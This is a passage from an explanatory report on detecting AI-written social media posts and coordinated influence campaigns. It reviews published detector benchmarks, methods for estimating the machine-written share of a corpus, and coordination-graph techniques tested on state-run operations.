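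In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models write one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier separated these replies from human ones with at least 85% accuracy, and with 70–80% accuracy after the researchers tuned the models to be more human-like. They conclude that AI replies remain clearly distinguishable, especially in emotional tone, which seems at first to contradict the evidence above.

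However, their classifier was also trained on output from the models it was judging. With such training data, the two studies report similar numbers, and the main difference between them is whether a defender is expected to have that data. Researchers studying simulated users, the case Pagan and colleagues had in mind, do have it, but a defender facing an influence operation usually doesn't.

The studies disagree about fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues found that it sometimes failed to make replies more realistic. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), which also studied replies on X, found that fine-tuned models came closest to human writing and that models that only received instructions remained easier to detect, consistent with the results of Dawkins and colleagues. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't guarantee a good imitation, but an operator can test a fine-tuned model before using it.

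### Why high scores often don't transfer

*MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) was the first large multilingual benchmark for detecting machine-generated social media posts. It contains 472,097 texts in 22 languages from five platforms. People wrote about 58,000 of them, and seven language models generated the rest. Classifiers learned easily from these texts, but their results depended on which platform the training data came from.

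Most of the machine-written texts in MultiSocial are rephrased human posts, and a detector trained on them can do poorly on posts from actual bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained a classifier on MultiSocial that reached an AUC of 0.974 on the benchmark's own posts. The same classifier reached 0.582 on Fox8-23, a collection of tweets from the ChatGPT-driven bots that Menczer had studied.

To improve detection, they created better training data by having two models imitate particular Reddit and Telegram users in particular conversations. This produced 263,594 pairs of human and machine messages, with the machine messages averaging 136 characters. Detectors that need no training, including Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, scored between 0.646 and 0.681 on them, while classifiers trained on the new data reached 0.969. On the real bots, those classifiers scored about 0.72, which was the best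 result in the comparison but still weak for judging a single post. The real bots were also easy cases, since researchers had found them through messages in which they revealed that they were bots.

Part of the gap between 0.97 and 0.72 may come from accidental clues. For example, the human messages in the training data contained links about seven times as often as the machine ones. CrisisFake tested for this kind of shortcut. Zhou and Zhan assembled 12,000 short English posts about disasters, half of them from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters. OSM-Det, a classifier built for social media, flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones at its standard threshold of 0.5. Fourteen other configurations, using Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars or a language model prompted to classify the posts, had AUCs between 0.402 and 0.517. At a false-positive rate of 1%, none of them caught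 more than 1.5% of the AI posts.

These posts were unusually hard to classify because many read like headlines, with a death toll and a place name, which leaves little room for different wording. In 7% of the sets, the AI post was identical to a lightly proofread human post, so no detector could have told them apart.

Retraining the final layer of OSM-Det on other disaster posts raised its AUC to 0.817. However, a simple classifier that used only seven surface features, such as length, hashtags and the presence of a retweet marker, scored 0.784 at separating original human posts from factual AI ones. When the researchers removed most of those features from the texts, the retrained detector's AUC on that comparison fell from 0.733 to 0.594. The detector had apparently learned mostly how the two kinds of post had been prepared. A high score from any trained classifier is suspect until the classifier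 has been tested on posts from a different source.

### Commercial detectors on newer models

Commercial services have the strongest results for single-text detection. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three of them on 1,992 human passages in English and matching AI passages from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Passages averaged from about 80 words for Amazon reviews to about 1,000 for novel excerpts. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same services on passages of about 500 words, using Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranges in the second row cover the four models.

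| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5: human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Same: AI passages missed | 1.3–2.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 2.7–37.3% |
| Epoch AI, default verdict: human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Same: AI passages missed, basic prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Same: AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

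Other tests also show that the leading services do well on long, unmodified text. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts or on the output of three recent models. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that the two services did much better on peer reviews than open-source detectors that need no training, which failed on newer models and varied prompts. So the poor results for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT on tweets don't show that all detectors perform poorly.

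Jabarian and Imas's most relevant result for social media is on stubs, their term for passages of under 50 words. Pangram's AUC on stubs ranged from 0.963 to 1, depending on the type of text and the model, and GPTZero's from 0.778 to 1. Originality.ai rejected some stubs as too short. These results are the best evidence that a detector can judge a short text on its own, and they are much better than any from the tests on tweets.

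This test is limited evidence about influence operations for two reasons. The AI passages came from standard models that had not been trained to write like a particular site's users. Dawkins and colleagues tested detectors on text from models trained this way, but they did not include Pangram. The test also used only 160 human stubs, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%.

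Pangram itself reports a false-positive rate of 0.01% on social media questions and answers. If that held for ordinary posts, the detector would wrongly flag only about 100 of a million human posts, and the low base rate would matter much less. Confirming such a rate would take about 30,000 human posts with no false positives, and none of the independent tests here included nearly that many.

Results also depend on which of a service's labels count as detecting AI. GPTZero and Pangram can both label a text "mixed", meaning partly human and partly AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both had very low false-positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT when only the "AI" label counted. Counting "mixed" as well, and accepting low-confidence verdicts, raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. The two services also sometimes label the same text differently. *AI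 use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI and 500 that it had labelled as human. GPTZero's label differed on 118 of the 1,000, even with "mixed" counted as AI.

The evidence outside English is thinner and less encouraging. Originality.ai was 96% accurate overall in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) but wrongly flagged 8% of human articles. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested several free detectors on Kazakh passages, some cut to 50 words, and one flagged 81.4% of the human texts. That detector's AUC was 0.292, so it usually rated human writing as more machine-like than machine writing.

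### Paraphrasing and imitation

Automatic rewriting reduces the accuracy of some detectors far more than others. When Jabarian and Imas passed their AI texts through a commercial tool designed to disguise machine writing, GPTZero missed about half or more of the texts in most genres. Originality.ai missed about 5% of the longer texts and up to 21% of the shorter ones. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer texts, and its miss rate on shorter ones rose only a little.

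In the study by Dawkins and colleagues, the classifier trained on the generator's posts generally detected tweets more accurately after repeated paraphrasing. Its accuracy on GPT-4o's paraphrases rose from 90.0% after one round to 94.0% after three, probably because each round replaces more of the human wording with the model's.

Imitating a person's writing makes a model's text harder to detect because it removes the model's habits. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 4% of the imitated blog posts and 25% of the imitated scientific writing, but missed nothing when the models wrote from a basic prompt. The models had seen only a few samples of an author's work, and the passages were 500 words long. An operator who fine-tunes a model and keeps the posts short can imitate more closely and give the detector less text to judge.

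### What one score is worth

How strongly a flag suggests that a machine wrote a tweet depends on how much effort the operator made, which the defender doesn't know. With GPTZero set to a 1% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of machine authorship by about 86 if the operator used GPT-4o with a simple prompt, but roughly halves them if the operator used the fine-tuned version. A low score doesn't help clear anyone, because human tweets and the fine-tuned model's tweets both nearly always receive low scores.

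A single-post score is mainly useful for catching operators who take no precautions, and for longer material. A campaign's fake news articles or blog posts may run to 500 words, and the best detection services make few mistakes at that length. For short posts, a high score can reasonably move an account up the queue for human review. Trokhymovych and colleagues advise against using their detector for automatic bans.

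Combining a detector's weak scores on single posts can make it much better at identifying bot accounts. One classifier had an AUC of 0.720 on single tweets from the Fox8-23 bots. Averaging its scores over each account's tweets raised the AUC to 0.989.

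## Estimating how much of a community's text is machine-written

A researcher can pool the posts from all of a community's accounts and estimate what share of them a machine wrote.

The simplest method starts from a detector's raw count. Suppose a detector flags 5.5% of a forum's posts, and it has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% and a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90%. If α is the machine-written share, then

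flagged share = α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR

and solving for α gives

α = (flagged share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this example, the formula gives (0.055 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen correction and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. About one flag in six is still wrong, and the formula can't be used to identify which ones.

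The estimate depends heavily on the detector's false-positive and true-positive rates. If the false-positive rate on this forum is really 2%, the estimate drops to 4.0%. The true-positive rate can matter even more, because it varies with the model that wrote the posts. It was only 12.9% for the best classifier that Dawkins and colleagues tried on tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. At that rate, the same 5.5% of posts flagged would imply that 38% were machine-written. GPTZero flagged that model's tweets less often than human ones, so a campaign using the model would slightly lower an estimate based on GPTZero, however many posts it added.

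### Estimating the share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, proposed a method that needs no detector. They treat a collection of text as a mixture of two probability distributions, P for human writing and Q for AI writing. The method then finds the α that makes the observed text most probable, which is the α that maximises

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)]

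where xᵢ is the i-th sentence. Nobody can measure the probability of every possible sentence, so Liang and colleagues looked only at adjectives. For each adjective, they counted the share of human sentences and the share of AI sentences that contain it. P(x) is the product of the human probabilities that each adjective in the sentence would appear and that every other adjective on the list would not. Q(x) is the same product with the AI probabilities. This treats adjectives as independent of one another, which is a simplification.

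With a single feature, the method gives the same answer as the correction formula. The trait in the earlier examples appears in 10% of people's posts and 15% of a model's. If it appears in 10.5% of a forum's posts, the estimated machine-written share is (10.5 − 10) / (15 − 10), or 10%. Using hundreds of adjectives adds many such comparisons, and some adjectives distinguish human from machine text much better than this trait does. "Meticulous", for example, became about 35 times as likely to appear in a sentence of the peer reviews for ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference.

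Liang and colleagues estimated P from ICLR reviews written between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT. For Q, they had GPT-4 review papers using the conference's review form. They then tested the method on mixtures of known composition, including reviews from two other conferences, NeurIPS and CoRL, that they had not used to estimate P.

| True AI share | Estimate, ICLR 2023 | Estimate, NeurIPS 2022 | Estimate, CoRL 2022 |
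|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 6.2% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 23.3% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

The largest error is 2.4 points, which is good enough to track broad adoption. But an estimate of 2% is compatible with no AI text, so the method would miss a campaign that supplies 1% of a forum's posts. The test also favoured the method, because the AI reviews in the mixtures came from the same model as those used for Q.

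In real reviews, the estimated share of machine-written sentences rose from 1.6% at ICLR 2023 to 10.6% at ICLR 2024, the first round after ChatGPT's release. At NeurIPS, it rose from 1.9% to 9.1%. EMNLP, a language-processing conference with no earlier data for comparison, had the highest estimate at 16.9%. Reviews for the *Nature* family of journals showed no significant rise.

Many of the reviewers may have supplied the opinions themselves, even where these percentages count the text as AI-written. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT expand a reviewer's outline into full paragraphs, the result counted as AI text, but the estimate barely moved when ChatGPT only proofread human reviews.

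The method can also compare groups within a collection. Among ICLR 2024 reviewers who never replied to the paper's authors, the estimated share was 13.3%, compared with 3.6% among those who replied four or more times. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) applies the method to consumer complaints, job postings, and press releases from companies and the United Nations.

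A theorem in the 2024 paper shows that the error shrinks at least as fast as the inverse square root of the number of sentences, so four times as much text should halve it. But the theorem assumes that P and Q are known exactly, and adding text does not correct a mistake in either.

### A quarter of the web, with caveats

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran an open classifier from Pangram on every page and the Binoculars detector on those containing English.

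Their statistical model extends the correction formula. It treats each page as either AI-involved or not, and each detector's probability of flagging it depends on which it is. The model estimates those probabilities together with the share of AI-involved pages, and the probabilities can differ between kinds of page.

The false-positive rates come mainly from the 30 snapshots taken before 2022, when the web contained very little AI text. Visokay and colleagues had set the classifier's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark texts, but it flagged 4.5% of the old web pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. To check that these flags were mistakes, they ran a newer commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 the open classifier had flagged.

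True-positive rates come from benchmarks, because no archive provides them in the same way. The classifier caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in RAID, but only 36% of the non-English texts in another benchmark, all of them from 2023-era models.

The estimate for August 2026 was 23.6% (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com domains and 5.8% on .gov domains.

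The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. After 2022, a rise in flags can mean more AI text or more false positives, and there is no collection of 2026 pages known to be human-written that could show which. Visokay and colleagues assume that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Most of their alternative models give estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. A model in which the error rates never changed gives 27.7%, but it fits the data worse. In a pilot on a smaller sample, they let the error rates drift continuously, and the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. They couldn't tell from the data whether the false-positive rate drifted continuously or changed once.

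The second detector, Binoculars, provides only a weak check. In the most recent snapshots, it flagged just 8–13% of the pages that the Pangram classifier flagged, so the estimate relies mostly on Pangram. "Roughly a quarter" is a fair summary for web pages with at least 500 characters of text, but the estimate isn't reliable to a decimal place. Visokay and colleagues state that their results don't cover social platforms, many of which a web crawler can't reach.

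### Estimates for social media

The figures for social media are less reliable. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) ran Fast-DetectGPT on nine million comments posted to 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. They excluded comments shorter than 250 tokens, which removed about three quarters of the total, and counted a comment as machine-written only if it scored at least 0.99. The monthly share peaked at 7.7% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.3% in r/askscience, both in July 2023. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.3%.

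La Cava and colleagues describe these figures as very conservative, and lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubles the estimate. But they did not correct for false positives, and a strict threshold doesn't replace that correction. In r/teenagers, the detector flagged comments from before ChatGPT's release, which they attribute to earlier text generators. These comments may instead be false positives, because they lacked punctuation and were highly repetitive, and repetitive text is easy to predict even when a person wrote it. The comparison between forums is therefore more informative than any single percentage. La Cava and colleagues also cite an estimate by Sun and colleagues, who used a different detector, that AI wrote around 2.5% of 982,000 Reddit posts from roughly the same period.

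LinkedIn appears to have far more AI text. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 public posts from June 2025 to February 2026 with EditLens, an open model that estimates how heavily AI has edited a text. These posts scored much higher than a sample from 2012 to 2022. Wu and colleagues did not use the scores to estimate the share of posts that were machine-written, though they cite a 2026 estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long-form LinkedIn posts. They also left out posts under 50 words. A defender therefore can't use either study to estimate how many of the short posts on a site like X are machine-written.

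### When the reference texts go out of date

An estimate made today uses values of P and Q that researchers measured earlier. The trait example shows how sensitive the estimate is to changes in those values. In each row below, the true AI share is 10%, and the researcher still assumes that people use the trait in 10% of their posts and models use it in 15% of theirs.

| What has changed | Human rate now | Model rate now | Rate in the forum | Estimated AI share |
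|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 15% | 10.5% | 10% |
| A new model uses the trait less | 10% | 12% | 10.2% | 4% |
| A new model uses the trait more | 10% | 20% | 11.0% | 20% |
| People use the trait slightly more | 11% | 15% | 11.4% | 28% |

Liang and colleagues measured the effect of an outdated Q by building it from GPT-3.5 output and testing it on mixtures containing GPT-4 text. The method estimated a true share of 10% as 14.7%. With this older Q, the estimate for the real ICLR 2024 reviews rose from 10.6% to 16.3%. The estimates were higher presumably because GPT-4 used the telltale adjectives even more than GPT-3.5 did. A later model that avoids those adjectives would lower the estimate, as would a model that an operator has fine-tuned on a community's own posts.

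Researchers can update Q by generating fresh text with current models, if they know which models people are using. Updating P is harder, because recent writing that is certainly human is scarce. La Cava and colleagues note that human style may also be changing as people pick up phrasing from the chatbots they read. P also shifts when a forum takes up a new subject or attracts more non-native speakers.

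P also differs between genres. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) applied the method of Liang and colleagues to computer-science abstracts from 2020 to 2022, when the true share of machine-written text should have been close to zero. The estimate was 1.9% for ordinary research papers but 13.1% for review papers, which included surveys and position papers. A researcher who skipped this check would have reported a large difference in AI use between two sets of human-written papers. Elazar and Antoniak used these rates to correct their later estimates, which works as long as human writing in each genre has not changed since.

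### What a sudden rise can tell an investigator

Whether an influence operation shows up in a corpus-level estimate depends first on its share of the text. Among everyone discussing the plant, the 400 posts from the 50 water-plant accounts raise the AI share by only about 0.05 percentage points, far less than any of the errors above. If the accounts all posted in one local forum that normally gets 2,000 posts a month, 10% of them written with AI by ordinary members, the share would rise from 10% to 25%. A good detector would register that increase if the operator used an unmodified model.

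A jump like this is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which accounts are responsible, and the same rise can occur when ordinary people start using AI tools. La Cava and colleagues tentatively link the peaks on Reddit to the release of new models. They also found that about 2% of active users had posted all the comments they detected, so a rise that comes from only a few accounts may still be innocent.

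A rise in the number of posts doesn't prove coordination either. Wu and colleagues found that posting frequency rose by 10.7% among LinkedIn authors whose AI scores rose noticeably over the study period, and by 4.5% among those whose scores fell. AI-assisted posts also received more engagement than the same author's other posts, which gives ordinary users a reason to keep using the tools. These posts contained more requests to comment, share or follow, so an investigator could mistake self-promotion for an organised campaign.

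Comparing topics within the forum is more useful than measuring the overall AI share. An investigator could track the AI share in threads about the water plant and in all other threads. A new chatbot or a general change in style should affect both, whereas a campaign about the plant would mainly affect the first. The investigator would compare how much each share changes, because the starting levels may differ for ordinary reasons. On LinkedIn, for example, the heaviest AI users wrote about politics in 1.6% of their posts and the lightest users in 5.9%.

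The investigator could also estimate the share separately for accounts opened in the past month, much as Liang and colleagues did for reviewers who never replied. Small groups make this imprecise. With 2,400 posts, an estimate from the trait alone would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would reduce that to about two points, but only if those rates hold for the forum and for the operator's model.

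Even if the estimated share of machine-written text clearly rose only among new accounts in the water-plant threads, those accounts would still include real newcomers as well as the campaign's. Separating the two requires evidence about the accounts, not just their text. Widespread ordinary use of AI may also complicate that step by making unrelated people's posts more alike.

### Acting against a whole community

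Overestimating how much of a forum's text is machine-written harms people only when someone uses the estimate to justify action against the whole group. An estimate that is ten percentage points too high does not by itself lead to any member losing an account.

In October 2025, arXiv, a website where researchers share papers, stopped accepting computer science review and position papers that had not already been published elsewhere. It cited a rise in AI-generated submissions but gave no figures. Elazar and Antoniak tested the claim and found it partly right. By their corrected estimate, AI generated 28.2% of the review papers posted in 2025 and 18.9% of the other papers. Pangram's detector gave 43.3% and 23.3%. The policy applies to all review papers, although by either estimate more than half were not AI-generated.

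arXiv's policy on reviews also misses most of the AI-generated papers. Elazar and Antoniak estimate that ordinary research papers include almost six times as many AI-generated papers as reviews do, because ordinary papers are so much more numerous. The policy would also affect fields unevenly, since it could exclude about half of all papers in computers and society but only about 3% in computer vision. arXiv could still defend the policy as a way to save its volunteer moderators' time, but that argument applies whether people or AI wrote the papers.

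This kind of mistake would be especially likely with communities that write in more than one language. The classifier in the web study flagged more than a quarter of the pre-ChatGPT pages that mixed English with another language, and a platform that relied on those raw flags would have concluded that AI wrote them.

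## Coordination graphs tested on known state campaigns

A coordination graph links accounts that behave alike, whether a person or an AI wrote their posts. It can sometimes show an investigator which of the new accounts in the water-plant threads belong to a campaign, which an estimate for a whole forum can't do. Most researchers build these graphs with some version of the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020).

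### Building the graph

The analyst guesses what behavior the operators would have in common and picks a trace that would show it. A trace can be a link, a hashtag, an image, a passage of text, a username or the time of a post. For example, accounts that promote the same website should stand out in a graph of shared links but might not in a graph of shared images.

The analyst then lists which accounts used which traces and gives rare traces more weight, because two strangers are much more likely to share a front-page story than an obscure blog post. One common formula is

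weight = ln(1 + N/n)

where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the trace.

Suppose 10,000 accounts discuss the water plant, and 5,000 of them have shared the local newspaper's story about it. Accounts A, B, C and D have each shared that story and three obscure links, each shared by only ten accounts. A and B have two obscure links in common, and no other pair has any. The newspaper story gets a weight of 1.10, and each obscure link gets 6.91.

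Analysts usually compare two accounts by cosine similarity, which is 0 when they have no traces in common and 1 when they use the same traces in the same proportions. In this example, it equals the sum of the squared weights of the links both accounts shared, divided by the sum for all four links each account shared. For A and B, this is (1.10² + 2 × 6.91²) / (1.10² + 3 × 6.91²), or 0.67.

| Pair | Links in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
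|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Any other pair | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

Weighting barely changes the score for A and B, but it almost removes the similarity that comes from the popular newspaper story. It doesn't help with accounts that share very little. If C and D had shared only that story, their similarity would still be 1. Analysts therefore drop inactive accounts first. Pacheco and colleagues required at least ten retweets when they looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts.

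Finally, the analyst keeps only the strongest links, such as the top 0.5%, and treats each set of connected accounts as a cluster. A percentage cut-off leaves some links even in a population with no campaign, so Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every cluster.

In one of their five case studies, they guessed that an operator might use the language model GPT-2 to reword each message but keep the same hashtags to reach the same audience, so they linked accounts that posted identical sequences of at least five hashtags in a day. In tweets about the 2018 US midterm elections, the largest cluster on one day contained 404 accounts. All of them had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president whenever someone died from gun violence. The accounts were coordinated, but the graph could not show whether they were deceiving anyone.

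### Adding time

Timing can make a shared action more suspicious. The simplest approach is a co-action window, which links two accounts only if they do the same thing within a set interval, such as sharing the same link within a minute of each other. Another approach divides time into bins and treats each bin as a trace. Accounts that repeatedly post in the same bins then look similar, even if their posts have nothing else in common.

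Pacheco and colleagues used 30-minute bins to look for accounts hyping cryptocurrencies so that insiders could sell at a higher price. They found such groups, along with many clusters of spam and advertising accounts that posted at the same times for other reasons.

Any fixed interval involves a compromise. A short one misses operators who space out their posts, and a long one links strangers. Bins also separate a post at 11:59 from one at 12:01. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, let the evidence fade gradually instead. Each time two accounts use the same item, the link between them grows by

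e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

where Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that used the item, and β sets how fast the evidence fades. Suppose β halves the evidence every hour. Two accounts that share an obscure link at the same moment, when 11 accounts have used it, add 0.1 to their score. If they share it three hours apart, they add 0.0125. Sharing the newspaper story at the same moment adds only 0.0002. The researchers choose β separately for hashtags, links, retweets and mentions, taking the value that divides each graph most cleanly into groups, so they don't need examples of known campaigns.

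An analyst can also compare accounts by the order of their actions. BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization) turns an account's history into a string of symbols, such as "p.T.r" for a reply, a post and a retweet separated by long pauses. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* cuts these strings wherever the account was inactive for more than an hour and measures how much each session differs from the one before. Ordinary people's behaviour varies moderately. Accounts in the same campaign tend to vary by similar amounts, even if they never post at the same time or use the same words.

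### Chance matches and null models

Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs. If one unrelated pair in a thousand passes the similarity threshold by chance, the graph will contain about 50,000 false links. A campaign of 50 accounts has only 1,225 pairs, so even if all of them pass, about 98% of the links will be false. Each account will have about ten false links on average. If the false links are random, nearly all 10,000 accounts will end up in one cluster.

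To set a sensible threshold, the analyst needs a null model, which gives the similarity to expect between independent accounts. Pacheco and colleagues left this for later work, and several of them returned to it six years later in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026). The method starts from a two-column list of accounts and the items they used. It shuffles the item column, which randomizes who used what but preserves each account's number of posts and each item's popularity. It approximates this shuffle with 100,000 random draws. The p-value for a pair of accounts is roughly the share of draws in which they are at least as similar as in the real data.

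The results show that a fixed similarity threshold would pick out many accounts simply for being busy. In data on a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had almost the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. This was surprising for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but random accounts with as many posts as the more active pair would usually have been more alike (p > 0.9). The median similarity between two equally active random accounts rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 at 500.

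Even with a null model, about 500,000 of 50 million pairs will have a p-value below 0.01 by chance. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that only about 5% of the links kept should be false. But they estimate each p-value from 1,000 shuffles, too few to reliably distinguish a one-in-a-thousand coincidence from a one-in-a-million one. Across 50 million pairs, a one-in-a-thousand rate produces 50,000 false links. Silva and colleagues don't correct for the number of pairs. They use p-values only to rank accounts, which avoids setting a threshold but leaves a moderator to decide how far down the list to act.

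The shuffle also treats everyone as drawing from the same pool of items, but real people stick to a few subjects. Two supporters of the same cause can look coordinated as a result, while most other pairs look less alike than they would under the shuffle. In the Cuban data, fewer than 1% of about 800,000 linked pairs had a p-value below 0.01, slightly fewer than chance alone should produce.

### Recognising a campaign nobody has seen

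Most tests use a public archive from Twitter (now X) of accounts it suspended for taking part in information operations, many of which it attributed to governments. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested whether a classifier could recognise a campaign from the shape of its coordination graph. They used more than 160 million tweets from ten campaigns attributed to sources including Russia, China and Saudi Arabia. For comparison, they collected tweets from members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users.

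For each group and each day, they built six graphs. One linked accounts through retweets within the group. The other five linked accounts through shared text, retweets, hashtags, mentions or links, if the accounts acted within a minute of each other. They summarised each graph with seven numbers, such as how many accounts it linked and the size of its largest cluster, and trained a classifier on the resulting 42 numbers. The classifier labelled a group's activity over a day or a week, not individual accounts.

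They reported results as F1, which combines precision and the true-positive rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × true-positive rate / (precision + true-positive rate)

F1 combines precision and the true-positive rate into one score, which is 1 for a perfect method and falls towards the lower of the two when they differ. When the classifier was trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, its F1 was 0.98. On campaigns and comparison groups that were not in its training data, the best F1 was 0.71, with a true-positive rate of 88% and a precision of 60%.

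False positives caused most of the drop. The classifier labeled Congress as a campaign when members reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address, and the UK Parliament as one on Remembrance Sunday. It also gave this label on many days when nothing notable had happened. The campaigns had little in common, so the classifier may have learned only crude rules that were general enough to apply to new ones.

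A third of the cases in this test were campaigns. If only one in a hundred were, precision would fall to about 3% at the same error rates. In a harder version of the test, where one case in nine was a campaign and there were fewer campaigns to train on, F1 fell to 0.40.

### Combining traces

Later studies mostly tried to identify individual accounts. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested five traces (shared retweets, shared links, identical hashtag sequences, similar text and very fast retweets) on campaigns from six countries or pairs of countries. With earlier researchers' strict thresholds, the average AUC ranged from 0.47 for similar text to 0.61 for shared links. Using the labels to choose the best threshold raised the range only to 0.52–0.72.

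No single trace worked for every campaign. Hashtag sequences linked 82% of the Cuban accounts to others but only 17% of the Chinese ones. So Luceri and colleagues merged the five graphs, linking two accounts if any trace linked them, and ranked accounts by centrality, a measure that is high for accounts with many well-connected partners. The average AUC rose to 0.83.

Silva and colleagues also found that combining weak evidence improved detection. They ranked accounts in nine campaigns by multiplying p-values across three traces and across all of an account's partners. This gave a mean AUC of about 0.75, compared with about 0.63 when they used only each account's most surprising match. The AUC for individual campaigns ranged from 1.0 for one Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, whose accounts looked less coordinated than the ordinary users.

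*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* reports a mean F1 of 0.88 over 32 campaigns. Graphs built from shared retweets, hashtags and posting times scored 0.53, 0.56 and 0.76 on the same data.

| Study | What the method had to do | Campaign datasets | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vargas and colleagues | Recognise an unseen campaign from a week of group activity | 10 | F1 0.71 |
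| Luceri and colleagues | Rank accounts using five merged traces | 6 | Mean AUC 0.83 |
| Silva and colleagues | Rank accounts using three traces and a null model | 9 | Mean AUC 0.75 |
| Pote and colleagues | Rank accounts using five traces and a null model | 26 | Median AUC 0.56 |
| *Behavior Change* | Classify accounts when the campaign's other accounts are already labelled | 32 | Mean F1 0.88 |

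The figure of 0.88 doesn't show whether the method can find a new campaign, because the classifier compared each account with the most similar accounts in a labelled set that included every other member of the same campaign. That approach would suit a platform that has caught part of a network and wants to find the rest. Each dataset also had equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, so flagging every account would already give an F1 of 0.67, and two of the three graph methods scored lower than that.

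The lowest result in the table is probably closest to what an outside analyst could expect from a new campaign. Pote and colleagues included campaigns with as few as four accounts, and their method did not learn from labelled examples. They scored each account by the largest number of traces linking it to any one other account. They also tried ranking accounts by centrality in a merged graph, but found centrality a weak signal because the graph connected at least 60% of all possible pairs in every campaign.

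Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 variants of graph and machine-learning methods on the same 26 campaigns. Their own method, which keeps each trace in a separate layer of the graph, ranked first on a measure they had designed to reward large, accurate clusters. It ranked second on average across all six measures, behind a simpler method that linked accounts for mentioning the same user at about the same time. An investigator may still prefer the layered method, because nobody knows in advance whether a new campaign can be detected through mentions. However, the layered method's most accurate cluster usually contained only a small part of the campaign.

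### Video platforms

TikTok has few public reposts and little text, so researchers need other traces of coordination. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2026) studied 1.35 million videos about the US presidential election, posted by 362,000 users between August and October 2024. They compared hashtag sequences, linked websites and posting times in five-minute bins. They also transcribed the speech in the videos and used an image model to find near-copies.

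For August, the hashtag graph revealed 68 accounts that used identical sequences of hashtags. Their usernames began with the same candidate's name, their videos carried the same watermark, and more than a third of the videos had AI-generated voiceovers. In September, the speech graph revealed 42 accounts that had posted identical audio at the same second over different pictures. Much of that audio appeared to be a synthetic imitation of the candidate's voice. Operators who generated the sound with AI still posted it in an obvious pattern. But the speech test required identical transcripts and identical times on at least two occasions, so an operator could have avoided detection by it by rewording the script or adding a short delay.

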